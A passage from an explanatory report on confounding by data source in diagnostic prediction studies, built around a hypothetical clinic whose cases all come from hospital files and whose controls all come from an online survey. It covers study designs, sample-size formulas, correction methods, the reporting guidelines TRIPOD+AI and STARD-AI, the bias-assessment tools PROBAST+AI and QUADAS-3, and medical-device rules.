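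| Groups compared | Symptom A | Blank occupation field |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hospital cases and 300 online controls | 3.5 (2.5 to 4.9) | 36 (22 to 58) |
| 300 hospital cases and 100 hospital patients without the disorder | 3.5 (2.2 to 5.7) | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.8) |

One hundred files are enough to show that the blank field has little or no association with the disorder, while the symptom remains predictive of it. A model retrained on the hospital patients alone would have an AUC of about 0.65, far below the original 0.889, but the lower figure would apply to the clinic.

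The 300 online controls add almost nothing to this model, because the difference between people with and without the disorder now comes from the hospital patients. The controls show only how hospital files differ from survey answers. They become useful again if the team also recruits online respondents who have the disorder. The team needs this fourth group to offer the model on a website, or to check whether the source affects ill and healthy people equally. For example, patients might describe their tiredness more dramatically to a doctor than on a form, while healthy people give the same answers in both settings.

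Checking whether the disorder has the same effect among hospital patients and online respondents takes more people than estimating its effect in one of those sources. Suppose answers to a question have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the team has 300 people in each original group and 100 in each new one. The margin of error is 0.23 points for the effect among hospital patients and 0.32 points for the difference between the effects in the two sources.

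The hospital patients should be a random sample of everyone referred for the suspected disorder. Holtman and colleagues warn that controls with one particular alternative diagnosis can make specificity look too high or too low.

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give a formula for the number of people needed to test specificity:

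N = specificity × (1 − specificity) / [SE² × (1 − φ)]

Here φ is the share of tested people who have the disease and SE is the standard error the team will accept. Whittle and colleagues generally suggest a 95% confidence interval no wider than 10 percentage points, which means a standard error of 0.1 / 3.92, or 0.0255.

| Expected specificity | Patients without the disorder | Consecutive clinic patients, if 10% have it |
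|---|---|---|
| 90% | 139 | 154 |
| 80% | 246 | 274 |
| 65% | 350 | 389 |

Measuring a sensitivity of 80% with the same precision would take 246 patients with the disorder, which means recruiting 2,459 consecutive patients. The clinic's team already has 300 hospital cases, so it lacks patients without the disorder, who are easier to recruit. It can't test the model on patients it used for training, so it needs additional patients if it also wants to retrain the model. Archive cases may also be more severely ill than newly referred ones, in which case the sensitivity estimate would still be too high.

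### Measuring the same people twice

Another design puts the same people through both procedures. Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019), in *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, sent nine healthy men to 12 brain-scanning sites for a total of 411 sessions. Because the men were the same everywhere, differences between sites had to come from measurement. The researchers also combined these scans with those of patients and healthy volunteers at the same sites to estimate how much each site differed in the people it recruited. The effects of measurement and recruitment were each at least as large as those of the psychiatric disorders.

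Subtracting the estimated measurement differences reduced this bias by 29%. But all the participants with autism came from one site, so the estimated effect of autism also includes whatever was unusual about that site's patients, which the travelling volunteers could not correct for.

The clinic could ask 50 patients to fill in the online form and code their hospital files as usual. If answers from the two sources each have a standard deviation of 1 point and their correlation is 0.8, the average difference between them has a margin of error of 0.18 points. With two separate groups of 50 people, the margin would be 0.39, and each group would need 250 people to reach 0.18. Testing the same patients twice therefore requires far fewer people, but it measures only how file and form differ, not how referred patients differ from healthy volunteers.

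### Which test supports which claim

Schuler and Schuler advise researchers to choose a test that matches the claim they want to make. The last column applies this advice to the blank-field model, assuming that another city's hospital files and survey answers have the same percentages as the team's own.

| Test | People tested | Claim it can support | AUC of the blank-field model |
|---|---|---|---|
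| Random split | New records from the same files and survey | The model separates these two groups | 0.889 |
| Held-out source | Everyone from a source left out of training | The model works in a new source | Cannot be calculated |
| External case-control sample | Hospital cases and online controls from another city | The result repeats with the same kind of recruitment | 0.889 |
| Prospective test in the clinic | Newly referred patients | The model works for this clinic's patients | 0.602 |

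Random splitting also reduces the data available for training, and *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* advises against it for this reason. The article recommends resampling, which reuses all the data, and holding out whole groups, such as hospitals, in turn.

The clinic's team cannot hold out either source, because only cases or only controls would remain for training. Using several hospitals and several surveys would not help, because a held-out hospital would contain only cases. The team could hold out a hospital and a survey together, but a model could again tell cases from controls by recognizing hospital files.

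The external sample in the table has the same flaw. Because it counts as external validation, a reader could easily take the second 0.889 as strong confirmation. Testing the model on later records from the same two sources, called temporal validation, would be no better. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* describes temporal validation as weak even for ordinary studies.

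Even when sources contain both labels, a poor result on a held-out source needs careful interpretation. In one of the mouse studies, the mutants had larger skulls than the controls, whereas in most of the others their skulls were smaller or about the same size. Schuler and Schuler's network could separate this study's mutants from its controls when it was trained on that study too, but did no better than chance when the study was held out. The network may have learned a real effect of the other mutations that did not apply to these mutants.

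A prospective test in the clinic measures how well the model works on the clinic's own patients, but a test large enough to measure specificity may still be too small to measure sensitivity precisely. Of the 154 consecutive patients needed to test specificity, only about 15 would have the disorder. If the model detected 12 of them, the confidence interval for sensitivity would run from 52% to 96%.

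### The overlap condition

Corrections that try to separate disease from source all depend on the same condition. In every source, the probability of disease must lie strictly between 0 and 1:

0 < P(disease | source) < 1

Under complete nesting, this probability is 1 in the hospital files and 0 in the online survey. Suppose the average answer to a question is 3.0 among the hospital cases and 2.0 among the online controls. A simple model adds an effect *d* for the disorder and an effect *h* for the hospital to the online controls' average:

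2.0 + *d* + *h* = 3.0

An effect of 0.6 from the disorder and 0.4 from the hospital fits the data perfectly, but so does any other pair that sums to 1.0, such as 1.0 and 0, 0 and 1.0, or −0.5 and 1.5. Ridge regression, which penalizes large effects, would return about equal values for both because its penalty favours an even split, even though the data contain no evidence for one.

Researchers often correct for a source by centring, which means subtracting the source's average from each of its records. If hospital answers average 3.0 and online answers average 2.0, centring gives both groups an average of 0. If disease accounted for 0.6 of the original difference and source for 0.4, centring removes both effects.

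If 100 hospital patients without the disorder average 2.4, the hospital's effect is 0.4 and the disorder's is 0.6. Ordinary centring would still remove too much of the disorder's effect. Three quarters of the hospital's patients are cases, so its overall average is 2.85, and subtracting each source's overall average leaves a difference of only 0.26 between all cases and all controls. Subtracting the average of each source's controls, 2.4 for the hospital and 2.0 for the survey, preserves the full 0.6.

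When a correction also adjusts for traits such as age, the sources must overlap on those traits too. In *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025) simulate two data sets, one with mostly younger people and one with mostly older people. Standard methods fit a trend to the data and extend it to ages that one source hardly covers. If the trend has the wrong shape, the sources can differ more after correction than before. Bridgeford and colleagues use only the range of ages that both sources cover. Their methods give no answer if the overlap is too small, which would be the correct result for the clinic's 600 records.

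### Matching and weighting

Matching pairs each case with a similar control. The clinic's team could choose online controls with the same ages and sexes as its hospital patients, so that the model couldn't use age or sex to tell the groups apart. But every pair would still consist of one hospital file and one survey response. The matched test of COVID-19 recordings could also match people by recruitment route, because both routes had supplied infected and uninfected people.

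Inverse-probability weighting gives more weight to people who were unlikely to enter the study, but it becomes unstable as the overlap between the sources of cases and controls shrinks. Suppose a team has 150 hospital cases and 150 online cases, but only five of its 300 controls come from the hospital and the rest are online. To give the controls the same mix of sources as the cases, each hospital control must count as 30 people and each online control as about half a person. By a standard formula, the 300 weighted controls then provide only about as much information as 20 unweighted ones. With no hospital controls, weighting cannot match the two groups' sources.

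Survey weights follow the same principle, but they come from a sampling plan that sets in advance each person's chance of being chosen. *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a nine-step guideline for using them, from data preparation to deployment. Four steps are essential for prediction. Researchers should keep the sampling plan information and use weighted statistics when preparing the data. They should also keep everyone from the same sampling cluster, such as a county, together when splitting the data, and weight both training and evaluation.

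Oh and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that predicts diabetes in a US health survey, which deliberately includes extra older people.

| Training | AUC in the sample | AUC weighted to the population |
|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 0.782 | 0.809 (0.786 to 0.827) |
| With weights | 0.782 | 0.830 (0.815 to 0.845) |

The first row describes a single model. Its AUC rises from 0.782 to 0.809 only because the second figure estimates accuracy in the source population, where older people are less common. Training with weights may have improved the model further, but the confidence intervals overlap. Oh and colleagues also reviewed 16 papers on such methods and found that none covered all nine steps and only two applied a survey-aware method to deployment.

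The guideline is sound advice when controls come from a properly sampled survey. It does not solve the clinic's problem, because a hospital archive and a volunteer panel have no sampling plan from which to calculate weights. Oh and colleagues list such samples as an open problem. Even ideal weights would make the 300 online controls resemble the general public, while the clinic needs to know about referred patients.

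### Harmonization and models that ignore the source

Harmonization software adjusts records from different sources to make them more alike. Some programs use the diagnosis to avoid removing differences that come from the disease. When diagnoses are unevenly spread across sources, later analyses can become overconfident if they treat the adjusted data as free of source differences. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* demonstrates this problem and shows that a larger sample does not fix it.

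*Cross-cohort generalization limitations in gut microbiome-based Alzheimer's disease classifiers*, a recent study, also found that correction can reduce accuracy. It tested models on groups of people held out of training. When one correction program used the diagnosis labels, the average AUC of logistic regression fell from 0.640 to 0.493, and the AUC in one group fell to 0.308. When the program ran without the labels, accuracy barely changed.

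Developers can also use domain-adversarial training to remove information about the source. One part of the network learns to predict each record's source, and the rest learns features that make this prediction fail. Under complete nesting, the source and the diagnosis are the same variable, so a network that removes all information about the source also removes all information about the diagnosis, and its AUC falls to 0.5. A milder version removes source information only among people with the same diagnosis. It has no effect here because those people already have the same source.

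### Declining to predict for some patients

Chauhan and colleagues published the journal version of their work on selection bias in October 2025. Their method identifies the people a model can serve and refers the others to a doctor, rather than trying to make the model work for everyone.

The simpler version, T-Net, has two neural networks. One is trained on the patients in the study to predict the disease. The other is trained to distinguish those patients from people who were left out, whose features are known but whose diagnoses are not. The first network makes a prediction for a new patient only if the second classifies that patient as similar to the study population. In the other version, MT-Net, both tasks share part of one network, which helps when data are scarce.

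Chauhan and colleagues tested T-Net on artificial data, a US telephone survey on diabetes and Mexican COVID-19 records. They introduced the selection bias themselves, so they knew the true answers for the excluded people. An ordinary network performed worse on the full target population than on people like those in the study, by about 7% in the artificial data, 3% for diabetes and 2% for COVID-19. The loss reached 22% in the hardest artificial setting. In the two medical data sets, T-Net's AUC always stayed within 0.005 of the ideal result.

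Existing corrections did less well. Statistically imputing the missing diagnoses gave the worst typical results in all three data sets, worse than those of the uncorrected network. Domain-adversarial training also did worse than the uncorrected network for diabetes.

The comparison favors T-Net because it makes predictions only for the people it accepts, while the ordinary network makes predictions for everyone. Both use the same network to predict the disease, so T-Net is no more accurate for any given patient. Its benefit comes entirely from filtering out patients for whom it should not make a prediction. This is valuable if a doctor can see those patients, but Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge an ethical concern if those patients mostly belong to disadvantaged groups.

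The method also assumes that recorded features explain who entered the study. Complete nesting violates this assumption, because the team excluded hospital patients without the disorder regardless of their features. Suppose the team trains the selection network on its 600 records and on 600 clinic patients without known diagnoses. Completed occupation fields are more common in the study than at the clinic, so the network would accept the 200 of every 1,000 patients whose field is completed and refer the other 800. The blank-field model would then classify all 200 as free of the disorder, although 20 of them have it.

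### What is possible with the mixed data alone

A bridging sample takes less time than the alternatives. If coding a hospital file takes half an hour, coding the 139 files needed to test a specificity of 90% takes about 70 hours. A clinic with 600 new patients a year would take about four years to recruit the 2,459 patients required to measure sensitivity to the same precision. It therefore makes sense to test specificity first, on hospital patients without the disorder, and to begin the long study only if the model passes.

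If the team cannot get even these files, it can claim only that its model separates one set of hospital records from one set of survey answers. The team can still remove features that obviously reveal the source, such as blanks and rounded numbers, and retrain the model. A fall in AUC would show how much the first model's score depended on those features, but the remaining accuracy could still come from less obvious differences between the sources.

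The team can also report a range of possible effects. In the example with averages of 3.0 and 2.0, suppose earlier research suggests that the hospital raises answers by 0 to 0.5 points. The effect of the disorder would then be between 0.5 and 1.0 points. This range depends on the assumption about the hospital's effect, which the team cannot test with the mixed data.

Another inexpensive check is to run the model on clinic patients who have not yet been diagnosed. Suppose the clinic knows from past years that about 10% of referred patients have the disorder, and the model flags 80 of the next 100. Even if it caught all ten patients with the disorder, it would have wrongly flagged 70 of the other 90, so its specificity would be at most about 22%. Fewer flags would not prove that the model works, since it could be flagging the wrong people.

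## What a study report must disclose about its cases and controls

Readers of the hypothetical team's article can recognize its main weakness only if the team reports that every case came from hospital files and every control from an online survey. A reporting guideline lists what researchers should disclose about a study, however well they designed it. To grade the design itself, reviewers use a set of questions called a bias-assessment tool. An article can therefore follow a reporting guideline perfectly and still describe a study with complete nesting.

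### Reporting guidelines: TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI

TRIPOD+AI applies to studies that develop or test a model for predicting a diagnosis or a future outcome. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) published its 27 items, many with several parts, in *TRIPOD+AI statement* after two rounds of surveys and a consensus meeting. They call the list a minimum and say it is not a tool for judging quality.

Authors who follow the TRIPOD+AI checklist describe the target population and intended use (item 3b), the data sources and how representative they are (5a), the dates (5b), the setting and number of centres (6a), the eligibility criteria (6b) and any treatments (6c). They also explain how and when they assessed the outcome (8a) and measured each predictor (9b), and how they handled missing data (11).

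Item 20b comes closest to revealing complete nesting. Under it, authors report participants' "characteristics overall and, where applicable, for each data source or setting", including the sample size, the number of outcome events and the amount of missing data. In a diagnostic study, an outcome event is a person with the disease. The clinic's team would therefore report 300 events among 300 hospital records and none among 300 survey responses. A reader who knows about confounding by source would see the problem, but no item requires the authors to explain it.

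The team could complete several other items truthfully and still give a reassuring impression. Under item 5a, it would report sources separately for the development and evaluation data, but not for the cases and controls. After a random split, it would list hospital records and an online survey for both data sets. Under item 16, which covers differences between the development and evaluation data, the team could report none. Items 7 and 8a cover whether data preparation and outcome assessment were consistent across sociodemographic groups, but this team's procedures differed between cases and controls.

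A diagnostic model can also fall under STARD, the guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) is the version on which the AI edition builds. Under it, authors state the eligibility criteria and the basis on which they identified possible participants, such as symptoms, earlier test results or a registry. They also state where and when they identified them, and whether they recruited them consecutively, at random or by convenience. Finally, they report the alternative diagnoses of participants without the disease. The clinic's team would have to report that its controls had none, which would also alert readers to the spectrum effect.

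The 2021 protocol for STARD-AI, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, warned that much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had been published without a reporting guideline written for AI. STARD-AI came out on September 15, 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's catalogue entry, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). A checklist from the research project *AUDIT-AI* lists 40 items, 14 of them new and specific to AI. They cover eligibility, recruitment, sampling and the source of the data. As with TRIPOD+AI, a team can comply by describing its two recruitment routes, even if all its cases came through one and all its controls through the other.

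### Bias-assessment tools: PROBAST+AI and QUADAS-3

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updates the main tool for grading prediction models. Reviewers answer 16 questions about how a team developed its model and 18 about how it measured the model's accuracy. The questions cover four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Reviewers then rate the quality of the development, the risk of bias in the accuracy figures, and the model's applicability to their own purpose. The table gives the answers a reviewer would probably give for the hypothetical study's accuracy figures.

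| Question, shortened | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 Was the design appropriate? | No | A study with healthy controls cannot measure specificity in referred patients |
| 1.3 Is the data set representative? | No | It has no referred patients who turned out not to have the disorder |
| 2.1 Did everyone's predictors come from a similar procedure? | No | Researchers coded the cases' files, and the controls answered for themselves |
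| 2.3 Were the people recording predictors unaware of the diagnosis? | Probably no | Whoever coded a hospital file knew it belonged to a case |
| 3.2 Did everyone's diagnosis come from a similar procedure? | No | Doctors diagnosed the cases, and the controls only reported being healthy |
| 4.5 Did the team avoid data leakage? | Yes | Nobody was in both the training and the test data |

A reviewer should rate the first three domains as high risk. The analysis domain could still receive a low rating, because Moons and colleagues define leakage as development data getting into the evaluation, and a clean random split prevents that. They sometimes allow reviewers to give a low overall rating to a model without external validation if its developers used a large data set and tested it internally. But this applies only when the other three domains already have low ratings, so the clinic's model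 would not qualify.

No question directly covers whether each source contained both cases and controls. If the team had recruited the cases in hospital and the controls online but given everyone the same form, the answer to question 2.1 would change to yes, and only the questions about participants and diagnosis would still count against the study. A two-gate study with identical measurement and one with complete nesting can also both be rated "high risk", although only the first can show that a model recognizes illness at all. Reviewers should record this difference in the space for explaining a rating.

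The other major tool, QUADAS, is for reviews of diagnostic accuracy studies. Reviewers using QUADAS-2 recorded whether a study had avoided a case-control design. The University of Bristol lists the next version, QUADAS-3, as published in February 2026. Its authors include Rutjes, who helped introduce the terms single-gate and two-gate.

Reviewers using QUADAS-3 first define the ideal accuracy trial for their question. They then draw a flow diagram of each study, choose which accuracy estimates to assess, and judge each estimate for bias in four domains: participants, index test, target condition and analysis. The ideal trial for the clinic would enrol consecutive referred patients. The flow diagram of the team's study would have two separate streams, one of cases and one of controls.

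Rating each estimate's risk of bias separately is useful because a single rating for the whole article can hide differences between estimates. If the team later added hospital patients without the disorder, its article would report both the original AUC of 0.889 and a within-source AUC of about 0.60. Reviewers could rate the first at high risk of bias and the second at lower risk.

### What a review of questionnaire studies recorded

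The 2024 review of questionnaires and machine learning for rare diseases shows how easily the literature can lose information about controls. Brauner and colleagues found 421 search results and kept 16 studies that applied machine learning to patient questionnaires, six of them on rare diseases. From each study they extracted the year, the number of questions, the answer scale, the algorithms, the input data, the performance, how the researchers had measured it and how they had developed the questionnaire. Their list did not include who the controls were, where they came from or how anyone had established that they did not have the disease.

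The review has an entry for selection bias, but it concerns the risk that the literature search missed relevant studies. According to another entry, patients often answered after their diagnosis, when they knew more about their disease. Four of the original articles did not specify the answer scale, and two did not specify the algorithm. Some gave only accuracy, without the numbers of cases and controls, which makes the figure impossible to interpret.

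Brauner and colleagues focus on recall, or sensitivity, which ranged from 0.69 to 0.98. Comparing studies by recall can miss most of the effect of source problems, because these may mainly lower specificity. The blank-field model had the same sensitivity at the clinic as in the study, but its specificity fell sharply. In the Hannover study of immune deficiencies, adding sick children to the controls also lowered specificity much more than sensitivity.

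The review partly guards against this by setting aside studies that gave no measure besides recall or had an F1 score of 0.5 or less. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged people who have the disease:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The threshold offers little protection when a study has equal numbers of cases and controls. A model that flags everyone then has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67, so it passes. The blank-field model passes easily with an F1 score of 0.84 in the study, but it would score 0.18 at the clinic, where only 10% of patients have the disorder.

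### How often published models comply

Recent reviews found large gaps in reporting, though they used different scoring methods and mostly covered other kinds of models. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026) examined 53 studies of models that predict how the disease will progress. On average, the machine-learning studies met 28% of the TRIPOD+AI requirements, while studies using conventional statistics met 38% of the older TRIPOD requirements. The checklists differ, so these percentages are not directly comparable. Many of the models probably also predate TRIPOD+AI, which came out in 2024.

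*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025) found an average reporting adherence of 60% in 28 studies of cancer patients. All 28 described their participants' characteristics, but only half adequately reported how they had measured the predictors. Measurement methods are as important as participants' characteristics for finding differences between the sources of cases and controls. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found that most of 75 sepsis studies described their data source and population, but only 41 had good reporting overall. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a common scoring system, which should make later adherence percentages easier to compare.

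*Predicting disease outcomes from remote monitoring using machine learning* (2026) reviewed 76 studies, 55 of them diagnostic, and rated 56 of the 76 (74%) as having a high risk of bias. Most of the high ratings came from the analysis domain, often because a study had too few participants with the outcome. The 74% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many teams chose unsuitable controls.

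Ratings for the participants domain alone vary enormously:

- *Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery* (2026) rated all 23 studies as high risk, because they were retrospective.
- *Performance of AI in Predicting the Progression of Gestational Diabetes* (2026) rated seven of ten as high risk, although it considered the data sources of all ten appropriate.
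- *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* (2026) gave a high-risk rating to five out of seven studies in its assessment.
- *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Management of Spasticity* (2026) rated none of its 22 studies as high risk in this domain.

Some of this variation must come from the reviewers. In the spasticity review, 20 of the studies did not report what share of eligible people took part, yet all received a low-risk rating for participants. In the bleeding review, a retrospective design was enough for a high-risk rating. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* (2026) rated a domain high risk if any answer in it was unfavourable, whereas Moons and colleagues say that one "no" should not automatically lead to that rating.

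None of these reviews counted studies with complete nesting, so its frequency is unknown. Reviewers could count these studies without a new tool by adding a column to their tables that records whether at least one source supplied both cases and controls.

### A report on the hypothetical study

The clinic's team can disclose the essential facts in one short table. The dates below are invented, and the last column lists the TRIPOD+AI items where each fact would fit best.

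| What to report | Hospital files | Online survey | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases and controls | 300 cases, 0 controls | 0 cases, 300 controls | 20b |
| Recruitment route | Archive search for the diagnosis | Volunteers on a survey site | 5a, 6b |
| Dates | 2019 to 2025 | Two weeks in March 2026 | 5b, 20b |
| Form | Notes by staff, coded by a researcher | Respondents' own answers | 9b |
| Occupation left blank | 240 of 300 (80%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | 11, 20b |
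| How the team established disease or its absence | Specialist's diagnosis | Self-report, no examination | 8a |
| Accuracy within the source | Cannot be calculated | Cannot be calculated | 23b |

The table needs separate columns for cases and controls. If the team pooled its records, it would report that 45% of occupation fields were blank, and readers could not tell that blanks were eight times as common among cases. Similarly, "data from 2019 to 2026" is true of the pooled records but hides that no case came from the same year as any control. A full table would have a row for each question showing how many values were missing. The table can also serve as a quick diagnostic check, as in the audit of mouse skulls.

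The row on ruling out disease needs more detail than authors usually give. "Healthy controls" could mean people who passed a medical examination, people who said they had never received the diagnosis, or people who did not mention having it. These groups contain different numbers of undiagnosed cases. Authors should report the exact screening question and how many respondents it excluded.

Abstracts need the same care. The team might write this sentence, in which every number is correct:

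"The model detected the disorder with an AUC of 0.889, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%."

The word "detected" is misleading, because the study cannot show that the model responds to the disorder. The sentence also gives no hint of who the controls were. A more accurate version would be:

"The model distinguished the hospital files of patients with the disorder from the online survey answers of volunteers who reported being healthy (AUC 0.889). No source contained both groups, so the model's accuracy in referred patients is unknown."

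The TRIPOD+AI list for abstracts includes data sources, eligibility criteria, setting, numbers of participants and outcome events, and performance with confidence intervals. Abstracts often omit these items. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* (2026), a review of AI in joint replacement, reports that Singh and colleagues checked abstracts from two 18-month periods against four of the criteria. No abstract met all four. Fewer than one in five gave a performance estimate with a confidence interval, and that share did not rise between the two periods.

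A confidence interval does not account for bias from the source of the cases and controls. With 60 cases and 60 controls in the test data, the 95% interval for the AUC of 0.889 runs from about 0.83 to 0.95, far above the model's AUC of 0.602 at the clinic.

### Rules for medical devices

Regulators also set expectations for the data behind diagnostic models sold as medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done this largely through non-binding documents. In 2021, it and the Canadian and British regulators issued principles stating that data sets should represent the intended patients. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers describe where their training and test data came from and how well the data represent those patients.

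Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. Providers must also account for the data's origin and the setting where people will use the system. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to such devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028. Under either date, the duties do not yet bind manufacturers in December 2026. The clinic's 600 records would be hard to defend as representative, but even representative data can be completely nested. If the cases were typical of all patients with the disorder and the controls typical of the general public, a model could still separate them by the form they had filled in.

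### Whether disclosure improves designs

There is good evidence that checklists can improve how studies are described, though sceptics object that the studies themselves remain just as poor. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* compares diagnostic accuracy articles in the journal *Radiology* from 2015 with articles from 2019, when the STARD checklist was compulsory. The share that stated whether participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series rose from 22 of 39 (56%) to 25 of 27 (93%), while the share that gave eligibility criteria hardly changed, from 82% to 85%. The first change is too large to be chance, but without a comparison journal, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the requirement.

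Evidence of better designs is harder to find. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* drew on 139 reviews that had used PROBAST, the predecessor of PROBAST+AI. High risk of bias was common, and its frequency stayed fairly stable over time despite the publication of important methodological guidance. Agreement between reviewers was low, so the ratings might miss a modest improvement, but they would probably have shown a large one.

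The objection is therefore mostly right about items that authors can complete with any data. A team can disclose that it used a convenience sample and still publish the same result. Within-source accuracy is different, because a team cannot calculate it when all the cases come from hospital files and all the controls come from the survey. If journals required teams to report this figure or state in the abstract that it could not be calculated, teams would have a reason to collect hospital controls or survey cases.

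Timing also affects whether a checklist can change a study's design. Collins and colleagues recommend using TRIPOD+AI early in writing, but by then a team has usually collected its data. Moons and colleagues suggest that funders apply the PROBAST+AI criteria to grant applications and ethics boards apply them to study proposals. At that stage, a table of planned cases and controls by source would show which cells were empty while the team could still recruit people to fill them.
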